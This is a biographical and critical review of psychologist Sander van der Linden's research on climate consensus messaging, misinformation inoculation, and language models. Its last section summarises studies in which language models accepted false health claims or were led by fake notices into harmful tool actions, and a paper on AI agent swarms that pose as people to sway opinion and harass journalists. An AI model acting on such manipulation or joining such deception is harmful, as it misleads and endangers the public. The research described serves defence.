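# Sander van der Linden: career, research and public roles

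## Who is Sander van der Linden, and how did he reach Cambridge?

Sander van der Linden (born 1986) is a Dutch social psychologist who studies why people believe false information and how they can learn to resist it. He is Professor of Social Psychology in Society at the University of Cambridge and directs the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab. He is best known for reviving psychological inoculation, the idea that a warning and a weakened, refuted example of a manipulation can prepare people to resist it. Before that he worked mainly on climate change. His main contribution from that period is the gateway belief model, the hypothesis that learning how far scientists agree on an issue changes people's own beliefs, which in turn changes their support for action.

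Four terms recur in his work. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have encountered it. Prebunking means countering misinformation before people encounter it, and inoculation is its main form.

His interest in propaganda began in childhood, according to the Pulitzer Center's *You Won't Believe This* (2024), a Science magazine profile. He learned that the Nazis had killed most of his mother's Jewish relatives, and he found antisemitic conspiracy theories still circulating at school. He says in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Cognitive Immunity*, a 2026 interview, that he came to science later and partly by accident, when he was playing in a punk band and discovered that the singer of The Offspring had a PhD.

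### Education and early posts

Van der Linden took his first degree, a Bachelor of Applied Sciences, at the HES School of Economics and Management in Amsterdam and at California State University, Chico. He then took a master's in public policy and human development at Maastricht University, specialising in the psychology of environmental behaviour. These details come from *Sander van der Linden*, a profile that the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) published as he was finishing his doctorate there. He had won a doctoral scholarship in 2010 and joined LSE's Department of Geography and Environment.

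Richard Perkins advised van der Linden's doctorate at LSE. His outside adviser was Anthony Leiserowitz of the Yale Project on Climate Change Communication, which studies public opinion on the climate. In 2012 van der Linden left London to work with Leiserowitz in person, and he stayed at Yale as a visiting research scholar until 2014. He was at Yale before Princeton, during his doctorate and not as a postdoc, so short biographies are misleading when they mention "Princeton and Yale" in that order, as they tend to do.

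From September 2014, van der Linden held a joint appointment in Princeton's psychology department and its school of public affairs, then called the Woodrow Wilson School. A notice from the Andlinger Center (2015), Princeton's energy and environment institute, describes him as a postdoctoral research associate there too. He was also a lecturer, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Sander van der Linden*, and directed Princeton's Social and Environmental Decision-Making Laboratory.

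He moved to Cambridge's Department of Psychology in 2016 and became a fellow of Churchill College the same year, according to the college's *Prof Sander van der Linden*. A department notice from the University of Cambridge (2020) announced his promotion to Reader, then the rank below professor, from 1 October 2020. The Cambridge University Reporter, the university's official gazette, listed his appointment to his current professorship in 2023.

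### The thesis

His LSE thesis, *The Social-Psychological Determinants of Climate Change Risk Perceptions, Intentions and Behaviours* (2014), rests on a national survey of the UK in two waves, with 808 people in the first and 501 in the second. Its best-known part asks why some people see climate change as a serious risk and others don't. Van der Linden sorted the likely reasons into three groups:

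- Cognitive factors, meaning what people know about climate change.
- Experiential factors, meaning how they feel about it and whether they have lived through extreme weather.
- Socio-cultural factors, meaning their broad values and the social norms around them.

Together, he reported, the parts of this model explained "nearly 70%" of the variance in risk perception. Variance measures how widely people's scores scatter: it is the average squared distance from the mean. If a researcher predicts each person's score from the factors above, some error remains, and the share of variance explained is

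R² = 1 − (variance of the errors ÷ variance of the scores).

An R² near 0.7 therefore leaves errors with about 30% of the original variance. That is a good fit for research on attitudes, but a typical error is still about 55% (the square root of 0.3) of what it would be if the researcher guessed the average for everyone.

The figure also doesn't mean that these factors *cause* 70% of people's concern. Someone who is already worried may read more about the climate, and so know more about it, and may be quicker to remember a flood as extreme weather. Something else, such as having politically active friends, may also raise both knowledge and worry. In another chapter of the thesis, for example, van der Linden concluded that feelings about climate change and the perception of risk influence each other in a stable loop. A second survey wave helps a little, because it shows which change came first,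 but it can't rule out an outside influence on both. To rule that out, a researcher has to change one factor at random and measure what follows.

### The gateway belief model

The belief that climate scientists agree with one another was a promising candidate for such a test. In earlier surveys, people who held it were also more likely to accept climate change and to support policies against it. At least 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans were changing the climate, but only about one American in ten put the figure at 90% or above. If people's beliefs about scientific agreement shaped their other views, correcting those beliefs would be an easy way to change public opinion.

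Van der Linden tried this with Leiserowitz and Geoffrey Feinberg, both of the Yale project, and Edward Maibach, who worked on climate communication at George Mason University. They published the result as *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Leiserowitz and Maibach have remained his main collaborators on the subject.

The researchers recruited 1,104 Americans from an online panel, with quotas to make the sample resemble the country. Participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they believed the climate was changing, how much of the change was due to humans, how worried they were, and whether people should do more or less about it. Ten groups then saw the message that 97% of climate scientists had reached this conclusion, presented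 in different forms such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor. An eleventh group, the control, read unrelated material, including news of a Star Wars series. Everyone then answered the same questions again, and the researchers pooled the ten message groups for the analysis.

The model has three links:

1. The message changes the estimate of scientific agreement. It rose by 12.8 percentage points relative to the control group.
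2. That change goes with changes in personal belief. For each extra point of perceived agreement, belief that climate change is happening rose by 0.12 points, belief in human causation by 0.15 and worry by 0.07. The two beliefs also added a little to worry.
3. Those changes go with support for action. Each extra point of worry came with 0.19 points of support, and each extra point of either belief with 0.08.

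Multiplying the coefficients along every route from the message to support for action gives a gain of roughly half a point on a 100-point scale. The first link is strong, but very little of the effect remains by the end of the chain. Van der Linden and colleagues stressed that this gain came from a single, brief message and argued that a campaign would repeat the message. They also found that Republicans responded more than Democrats, whereas some scholars had expected the message to backfire on the political right. Part of the difference may be that Democrats started with higher estimates and had less room to move.

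### Kahan's objection

The main critic was Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor known for arguing that people interpret scientific evidence in line with their group loyalties. He reanalysed the team's public data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017) and accepted the first link but not the rest. After the experiment, the message groups scored only 2.5 points above the control group on support for action and 1.3 points above it on belief that climate change is happening, differences that could easily arise by chance.

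Kahan had two explanations for how the published results had hidden this. The before-and-after averages for beliefs and support combined the message groups with the control group, so a reader could mistake a rise that occurred in both for an effect of the message. And the statistical model let the message directly affect only perceived agreement. He argued that the later links were ordinary correlations of the kind the experiment was supposed to improve on. He also worried that some people who were told "97%" and then asked for the percentage would just repeat the number.

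In their reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach compared how far each person's answers had moved, whereas Kahan had compared only final answers. Measuring change is a more sensitive test because people start from very different places. On that measure, the message significantly raised worry and belief in human causation. The average changes in support for action and in belief that the climate is changing still missed the usual two-sided threshold for significance. They attributed this to the unequal group sizes, with 989 people in the message groups and only 115 in the control group. They added that an indirect effect can be real even when the overall difference is too small to detect.

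They are more convincing on change scores, since there is little point in asking everyone twice and then ignoring the first answer. But Kahan's complaint about the pooled averages looks fair, and his point about correlation still partly holds. The researchers randomised the message but not worry, so the link from worry to support for action still depends on the assumption that nothing else affected both.

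### Larger tests

More data could at least settle whether the message affects the later variables. In *The gateway belief model* (2019), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach repeated the experiment on 6,301 Americans, this time split almost evenly between message and control. To hide its purpose, they included questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told participants that the 97% statement was picked at random from a large database of media statements. This made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers wanted to hear, but they could still repeat the number they had just read.

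Perceived agreement rose by 16.8 points in the message group and 0.6 in the control group. Every other measure also rose significantly, though support for action rose by only 0.11 on a seven-point scale in the message group, compared with 0.03 in the control group. Conservatives again raised their estimates of agreement more than liberals did, and van der Linden and colleagues saw no sign of a backfire.

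The newest cross-country test gives less support to the final link. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, with van der Linden as last author, studied 10,527 people on six continents and registered their hypotheses in advance. The table compares their results for the 97% message with those of the American replication, using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation.

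| Outcome | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The effects shrink in much the same pattern, but the effect on support for action is close to zero, and Većkalov and colleagues counted the result as weak evidence against a direct effect. A second version of the message, which added that 88% of climate experts call the situation a crisis, was no more effective. The samples were also far from representative. About 68% of participants had a university degree, and only nine people were from Lebanon. For beliefs, worry and support, the team compared only answers given after the message, which is the less sensitive method. The two studies may not conflict,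 since an effect on support for action of around 0.04 to 0.08 falls within both margins of error.

Two later papers are more favourable. Rode, Remshard and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*, combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that the message did raise support for action downstream. Zeng, van Prooijen and colleagues' *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a preregistered replication in China, also suggests that consensus messages can build support there. Van der Linden is an author of both papers and of the other large tests described here, so the model would benefit from more large replications by people with no stake in it. Some outside evidence is less favourable. Kahan cited an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which a consensus message raised belief in human causation but not support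 for climate policy, and the change in belief had faded six months later.

The model also applies when perceived agreement falls. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two American experiments, with 207 and 755 participants, in which people read climate misinformation. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement dropped, and lower support for action followed through the same chain of beliefs. Van der Linden had come across a possible defence against such misinformation long before, as a visiting student at Yale, in the psychologist William McGuire's Cold War papers on inoculation.

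## What has his Cambridge lab found about resisting misinformation, and does it hold up?

Van der Linden brought McGuire's idea to the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab, in the university's Department of Psychology. The lab also studies risk perception, climate opinion and social media, but its inoculation research has drawn the most public attention.

Jon Roozenbeek has co-written many of the inoculation papers and co-developed several of the lab's games. His Cambridge doctorate was on media and identity in the breakaway "People's Republics" of eastern Ukraine, according to PRSA's *Jon Roozenbeek*, a short biography. He now also directs an Influence and Technology Lab and is an associate professor at VU University in Amsterdam, according to the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Academic staff*. Rakoen Maertens, a former manager of the lab, worked on psychological test design and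 on how long inoculation lasts. Melisa Basol studied attitudes and led a controlled test of the game Bad News. Steve Rathje studied misinformation and political polarisation on social media. Basol and Rathje both finished their PhDs in 2022.

The lab's two most important outside partners are Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist at the University of Bristol who also works on correcting misinformation, and Beth Goldberg, who works at Jigsaw. Jigsaw is a Google unit that helped the lab make its videos and test them on YouTube.

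### McGuire's vaccine

At the end of the Korean War, 21 American prisoners chose to go to China instead of home, and many Americans blamed brainwashing. William McGuire, then a young social psychologist, wondered whether people could build up resistance to persuasion as they do to a virus. In the 1960s he worked out a treatment with two parts:

1. A warning that someone may try to change your mind, which gives you a reason to prepare.
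2. A weakened dose of the argument, together with a refutation, which gives you practice in answering it.

The dose of misinformation has to be weak enough that nobody believes it. The Pulitzer Center quotes van der Linden and Roozenbeek as writing that "the goal is to raise eyebrows (antibodies) without convincing (infecting)."

McGuire mostly protected beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing your teeth. Van der Linden's lab applied the treatment to contested subjects, on which many people have already heard the misinformation. It also had people practise recognising methods that many misleading claims share. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) distinguishes this technique-based approach from issue-based inoculation, which refutes a particular claim in advance. Issue-based messages can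 be very specific, but someone has to foresee each claim and write a message for it. A lesson on techniques might work for claims that nobody has invented yet.

### The climate petition

The lab's best-known issue-based experiment was about the scientific consensus on climate change, the first belief in the gateway belief model. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) first asked 1,000 Americans to rank six common misleading statements by how familiar and persuasive they were. The claim that scientists disagree ranked highest on both, so the researchers chose a real petition that denies any evidence of coming catastrophic warming and, according to its website, has been signed by over 31,000 American scientists.

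They then recruited 2,167 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to six groups. Before and after the treatment, everyone estimated the percentage of scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change.

| What the group saw, in order | Change in estimate (points) | Size of difference from control (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzle (control) | +0.4 | – |
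| 97% consensus message | +19.7 | 1.23 |
| Petition | −9.0 | 0.48 |
| Consensus message, petition | −0.5 | 0.04 |
| Consensus message, general warning, petition | +6.5 | 0.33 |
| Consensus message, general warning, detailed refutation, petition | +12.7 | 0.75 |

The petition almost exactly cancelled the gain from the consensus message. The general warning told people that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided, and repeated that scientists hardly disagree. This preserved about a third of the gain. The detailed refutation pointed out that the petition's signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% had a background in climate science. It raised the preserved share to about two-thirds. The general warning made a particular difference among Republicans, whose estimates of scientific agreement fell by 8.0 points when they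 saw the consensus message and then the petition, but rose by 6.9 when they got the warning in between.

These effects are large, but the test conditions were favourable. Participants read a rebuttal of the document they were about to see, and answered immediately afterwards. The general warning also repeated the consensus message, so some of the benefit may have come from the repetition. And raising people's estimates of scientific agreement does little to increase their support for climate action, as the gateway experiments showed.

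### Bad News

For technique-based inoculation, the lab worked with DROG, a Dutch media platform, on Bad News, a free browser game described in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019). For about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. Players can earn six badges, for impersonation, emotional content, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. They produce the misleading material themselves because McGuire had suspected that people learn more by making arguments than by reading them.

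Over three months in 2018, more than 14,000 players rated the reliability of a few posts on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after the game. The average rating fell from 3.00 to 2.30 for a post from an impersonated account (*d* = 0.36), from 2.47 to 1.97 for a conspiracy theory (0.35) and from 2.37 to 1.92 for an attack on the mainstream media (0.30). In a smaller sample collected later, the rating of a polarising headline changed less (0.16). Ratings of two genuine news items changed by 0.05 points or less.

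Roozenbeek and van der Linden acknowledge that the study had no control group. They thought it would be unethical to turn away half the visitors to a free educational game. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the game and how much from rating the same posts a second time. The players had also chosen to take part, and 75% of them were men.

The lack of a control group also weakens the paper's finding that the most gullible players improved most. Their ratings of fake items fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.19 for the rest. But people who give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a lower one the second time, whether or not they play a game in between.

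*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) added a control group that played an unrelated game. The study used 196 participants and 18 fake headlines, and found that playing Bad News made people better at spotting the techniques and more confident.

### The videos, in the laboratory and on YouTube

A 15-minute game only reaches people who want to play it. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) instead tested five 90-second cartoons, each about a single manipulation technique. In the laboratory studies, 5,416 Americans watched a randomly assigned video, either one of the cartoons or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, seeing either a manipulative or a neutral version of each, also chosen at random.

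The main outcome was discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of neutral and manipulative posts. The table shows each video's effect on discernment as Cohen's *d*.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
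| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

People learned to name the technique fairly well. The effect on what they trusted was at most about half as large, and the effect on what they would share was usually smaller still. The sharing effect for incoherence and the trust and sharing effects for scapegoating could have arisen by chance. A repeat of the emotional language study a year later, with 1,068 people, found somewhat larger effects on all three measures.

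For the field test, the team ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, some viewers saw a single headline and chose which technique it contained, if any. The researchers compared 11,432 viewers with 11,200 similar users who hadn't seen a video. Across both videos the effect was *h* = 0.09, where *h* measures the difference between two percentages. If about half of people answer correctly, that is a gain of four or five percentage points. The effect was just below 0.10, which the team had decided beforehand was the smallest effect worth having. It was 0.13 for the false dichotomies video and 0.05 for the emotional language video.

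A small effect may still be good value at about five cents a view. But the field test is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Users could skip the advertisement, and the treatment group came from those who had watched at least 30 seconds, so they may already have been more patient or interested. Every headline was also manipulative, so someone who remembered only that the video was about emotional language could correctly choose that answer without thinking.

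### More discerning, or just more suspicious?

That last weakness is the basis of the main technical objection to the lab's work. Suppose a reader judges ten true and ten false headlines before a lesson. The table shows two ways the reader's judgments might change afterwards.

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called false | Discrimination (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
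| Before the lesson | 8 | 6 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After, if more discerning | 9 | 8 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After, if more suspicious | 6 | 8 | 1.09 | +0.29 |

In both cases the reader now catches eight false headlines instead of six, so a researcher who counts only those would report the same success. But the suspicious reader has also started to reject true news, and is no better at telling true news from false.

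The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a method that researchers first developed for radar operators. Let *H* be the share of true headlines that the reader calls true, and *F* the share of false headlines that the reader calls true. Then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A higher *c* means a greater readiness to call anything false.

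In 2023 the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied this kind of analysis to the lab's own data on Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They found that the games generally made players more suspicious without making them better at telling real news from fake. In Basol's experiment, for example, the effect on this ability was 0.09, which was not statistically significant, while the shift towards suspicion was 0.47. The original Bad News study showed some gain in this ability, but its two genuine items were that Donald Trump wanted a border wall and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players already rated these near the top of the scale, and a general rise in suspicion was unlikely to make anyone doubt them.

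Researchers outside the lab found the same pattern in new data. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), Graham, Skov and colleagues tested 353 Canadian undergraduates and found that the game made players more suspicious of headlines but no better at telling true ones from false ones. They also showed how the choice of test headlines can make a general rise in suspicion look like a benefit.

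The lab replied to the critics with an analysis that used the same measures and far more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, including Lewandowsky and van der Linden, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025). They reported that games and videos improved discrimination and didn't increase response bias.

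In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article on the dispute, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group itself. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are too obviously fake, adding more experiments like them doesn't correct it. Stafford still became more inclined to think that inoculation works, which seems about right.

Other analyses don't settle the matter. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation made them readier to call items false but no better at telling true items from false ones. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at this, so part of the problem may be effort rather than skill. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, presented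 an unfinished meta-analysis and said it was not yet clear whether such lessons improve people's ability to tell true from false or make them readier to call items false.

Two recent outside experiments are informative but not decisive. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) followed up an Indian study of 1,002 people that had found an unusually large gain in the ability to tell true headlines from false ones after they played Bad News (*d* = 0.45). Everyone in that study saw headline set A before the game and set B afterwards, so set B may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants. The chance that a participant rated a random true headline above a random false one was 73% before the game and 72% after it.

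That is evidence against a gain as large as 0.45, though the margin of error allows for a very small one, up to about 0.1. The test also had only two true headlines in each set and no control group, and two of its three authors had written the 2023 critique. The lab has tried adding feedback exercises to the game. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, discrimination then improved by only 0.06 in an experiment with 2,558 people.

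For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) wrote their own lesson on persuasion techniques instead of using the lab's materials. They added a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Among 749 American adults, the gap between ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. It grew by 0.42 on claims whose topics participants found unfamiliar, and belief in true claims stayed the same. This is modest support for technique-based teaching in general. Guo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped participants tell true claims from false ones only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

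The evidence is currently stronger for the videos than for the game. The laboratory tests of the videos used random assignment and about as many neutral posts as manipulative ones, though the lab and Jigsaw ran those tests themselves.

### How quickly it wears off

Nearly all of these studies tested people within minutes or hours. The lab's main answer to the worry that the effects fade is *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), which reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Van der Linden, Lewandowsky and Jigsaw staff again co-wrote the paper.

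The climate text's effect started at 0.74 and fell to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The effect of the Bad News game started at 0.78, but was 0.24 and no longer significant after nine days, and was not significant after 29 days either. This effect was measured by how unreliable people found misinformation, so even the initial figure may include some general suspicion. The emotional language video's effect on discernment started lower, at 0.30, but was still 0.23 after 29 days. That conflicts with the paper's discussion section, according to which the video effects lost significance within two weeks unless people had a booster.

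Boosters helped in some cases. People who read the climate text again after eight days showed an effect of 0.48 at the end of the month, although the advantage over a single reading was not statistically clear. For the video, a reminder of how emotional manipulation works produced an effect of 0.44, while a reminder of the threat alone produced 0.26, only slightly more than with no booster. A second game had no significant effect on ratings after 29 days. Maertens and colleagues concluded that people stay resistant mainly for as long as they remember the lesson, whereas McGuire's theory put more weight on the motivation that comes from feeling threatened. They also warned that the vaccine comparison can mislead, since psychological inoculation protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner.

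### Does misinformation have telltale marks?

A more basic objection is that there may be nothing general to teach. A reviewer of van der Linden's book *Foolproof* argues in Boston Review that the idea of a misinformation epidemic depends on a shifting definition. If misinformation means anything misleading, it is everywhere, including in selective reporting by good newspapers. If it means plainly false claims, most people in the well-studied Western countries see very little of it, and those who see a lot have often sought it out.

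The reviewer also denies that false claims have intrinsic features that give them away. Whether a claim is true depends on the world, and honest people use the techniques in Bad News too. Martin Luther King's most famous speech is highly emotional, feminists and anti-racists have polarised opinion, and senior Catholic clergy really did conspire to hide child abuse. Some of the most effective propaganda consists of carefully selected true stories, which people can't detect by learning about style. On this view, participants in the lab's experiments learn to spot the features that the researchers wrote into the test items rather than falsehood.

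The YouTube paper gives a partial answer. Roozenbeek and colleagues say that one reason to teach techniques is that it is often hard to establish what is true, especially in politics, and that their manipulative posts were not always false. This aim is coherent, and it suits false dichotomies, which are bad arguments whoever makes them. It suits emotional language less well. One headline in the field test began "What this airline did for its passengers will make you tear up", which is clickbait but hardly dangerous. The lab has reasonable evidence that its methods give people a small, short-lived benefit in resisting manipulation. The claim that they also protect people from falsehood depends on false claims using the techniques more often than true ones do.

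Guo and colleagues mapped 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of them, and conspiracy theories were closely linked with fear and fabrication. That comparison also needs a similar count for true news, which may use some of the same techniques. A study cited by Seabrooke and colleagues found highly polarised coverage of COVID-19 in reputable newspapers.

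## How did AI enter his research, and what does he say about it?

AI came into van der Linden's research as a source of false headlines for tests of discernment. When these tests use real-world fake news, some participants will have seen it before and may simply remember that it was false. His group therefore had a language model write false headlines that no participant could have read.

### The Misinformation Susceptibility Test

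The headlines went into the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST), a short quiz in which people sort headlines into real and fake. The group used GPT-2 to produce them, as Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and it was a much weaker system. Van der Linden mistakenly called it ChatGPT in CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, where he said that the group had used ChatGPT "before it was cool". The University of Cambridge also made this mistake, crediting "ChatGPT version 2".

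Van der Linden is the paper's last author. The team built the test in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-2 sample items from five existing questionnaires, mostly on conspiracy beliefs, and it generated thousands of fake headlines. They threw out duplicates and irrelevant items, then added real headlines from outlets such as Reuters and the Pew Research Center. This left a pool of 413.
2. Four misinformation researchers from different countries sorted the pool independently. The team kept the 289 headlines that at least three of them sorted correctly.
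3. Three people, one of them new to the headlines, cut these to 100.
4. Then 409 Americans sorted all 100, and the team picked ten real and ten fake headlines that were good at telling strong judges from weak ones.

For the last step they used item response theory, which gives the chance that a person sorts a headline correctly as

P = 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the person's ability, with 0 as the average, and b is the headline's difficulty. The value of a shows how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability near that difficulty. The formula starts from 0.5 because a guess is right half the time. An average person has about a 99% chance of recognising "The Government Is Knowingly Spreading Disease Through the Airwaves and Food Supply" as fake (a = 5.60, b = −0.76). For "Government Officials Have Manipulated Stock Prices to Hide Scandals" (a = 3.50, b = 0.53),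 the chance is 57%.

The team then checked the test on 7,674 people in Britain and the United States. Scores mostly behaved as a measure of discernment should. In the first sample, they correlated at 0.58 both with accuracy on a separate set of claims about COVID-19 and with the same people's scores eight or nine months later. In one American sample, however, the correlation with test items from the Go Viral! game was 0.26, while the team had predicted at least 0.50. The correlation with the lab's older set of misleading headlines was 0.54, but the researchers had used headlines from that set to prompt GPT-2, so this check is partly circular.

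The MIST has separate scores for spotting real news, spotting fake news, and leaning towards distrust or credulity, so it can distinguish better judgment from general distrust, as critics of the Bad News studies wanted. Its weak point is its fake headlines, which Maertens and colleagues acknowledge often feature governments, vaccines and manipulation because the samples they gave GPT-2 did too. One of the real headlines, by contrast, is about a hotel chain removing small bottles from its bathrooms. A person can therefore do well by rejecting anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory. The MIST also hardly tests for misleading stories with a grain of truth, though van der Linden himself told CJR that these are much more common than wholly invented stories, which he said aren't the main problem.

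### Bias in language models

Van der Linden later began to study language models themselves, often with Yara Kyrychenko, a doctoral student at Cambridge who had also worked on the MIST. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether 56 models favour "us" over "them", as people do. They collected 2,000 sentences from each model, beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used a second program to rate each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. They did the same with human-written text from the web. They also gave three families of models extra training on posts by American Republicans and Democrats.

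The first column shows how much higher the odds of a positive sentence were after "We are" than after "They are", and the second shows how much higher the odds of a negative sentence were after "They are".

| Source of the sentences | "We are": positive | "They are": negative |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | +93% | +115% |
| Human-written web text | +68% | +69% |
| Three model families, before partisan training | +86% | +82% |
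| The same families, after partisan training | +361% | +550% |

Most models were about as biased as human writers, and extra training on the partisan posts made them far more biased. When the researchers removed the positive "We are" and negative "They are" sentences from those posts, a small version of GPT-2 ended up no more biased than before the extra training. This is good evidence that the training text causes the bias. Models tuned to follow instructions, as consumer chatbots are, were generally less biased, but the bias also appeared in real conversations between people and chatbots.

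It's less clear that the bias amounts to hostility between groups. Much of what people write after "We are" on the web may be self-promotion, and one model's positive sentence was about "a group of talented young people". The models are also several generations old.

### A vaccine for the models

In 2026 van der Linden and Kyrychenko argued in a commentary for The Lancet Digital Health that language models need "immunisation" of their own. They were responding to a study from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. The Mount Sinai team gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health claims, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Models were especially likely to accept a claim written in authoritative clinical prose, such as a hospital discharge note. The team also reworded the claims using logical fallacies, and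 most of these fallacies made models less likely to accept the claims.

Van der Linden and Kyrychenko recommend inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. The hope is that the model will associate the falsehoods with that instruction and answer truthfully when a user asks it to be helpful. This only loosely resembles McGuire's treatment, since nobody refutes the false claims. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a closer equivalent, which pairs every false claim with a correction and uses these pairs for 5–10% of the training text.

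Tests of related methods have had mixed results. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices, for example about payments or changed schedules, and simulated tools for acting on them. A plain warning reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, by 8 to 21 percentage points. Adding misleading examples with refutations, as in a human prebunk, worked no better than the warning alone. In a separate test of credibility ratings, most of the messages made models more suspicious in general but did little to help them tell good content from bad. Critics say Bad News has the same effect on its players.

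Kanaan and colleagues got larger effects from extra training, which taught two models to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones. When they tried the models on real scams and false claims, harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% in one model and from 87% to 16% in the other, though the second also completed fewer legitimate requests (84%, down from 98%). In these tests, the researchers first asked the model how credible the message was. Without that question, the trained models still took the harmful action 71% and 44% of the time. Training a model to refuse is also different from inoculation prompting, so whether van der Linden and Kyrychenko's specific proposal works remains an open question.

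### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument, again without an experiment. Its 22 authors include van der Linden, Kyrychenko, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Nobel-winning journalist Maria Ressa. Most of the names are listed alphabetically, so van der Linden's place near the end doesn't mean he directed the work.

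They define a swarm as a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared goal but vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. Thousands of them could pose as unconnected people and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. This might work because people are often influenced by what others seem to believe. A swarm could also harass journalists and politicians, or fill the web with false text for future models to learn from.

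Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. They want platforms to look for suspicious coordination. They also want stronger proof of identity online, less advertising revenue for manipulators and an international network to publish evidence of campaigns. Two smaller suggestions, prebunking for people and immunisation for models, clearly show Van der Linden's influence.

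They compare swarms with Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. They think the operation shows the limits of human labour, which AI can remove. But labour costs may not be the main reason the operation had so little effect. Cheaper propaganda won't be much more effective if most voters never see it or ignore it when they do.

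### His predictions, and the 2024 elections

Van der Linden has publicly expressed worry about AI, but also some hope. In June 2023 he told CJR that ChatGPT was good at writing prebunks and that people could use AI to mass-produce accurate content. He added that "it will always be a race", because others would use it to deceive. He later co-authored a 2024 preprint on AI-assisted inoculation against false stories about elections.

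In a WIRED article about the year ahead, he predicted that AI-generated misinformation would reach the 2024 elections and that many voters wouldn't recognise it. The first part was a fairly safe prediction and came true, with deepfakes in campaigns in countries including Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Sanders (2024) concluded that AI's role had definitely not been all bad in a year when 3.7 billion people in 72 countries could vote. One researcher told PolitiFact that AI's impact on the American election may have seemed muted because "traditional formats were still more effective", and that Instagram accounts with large followings used AI less.

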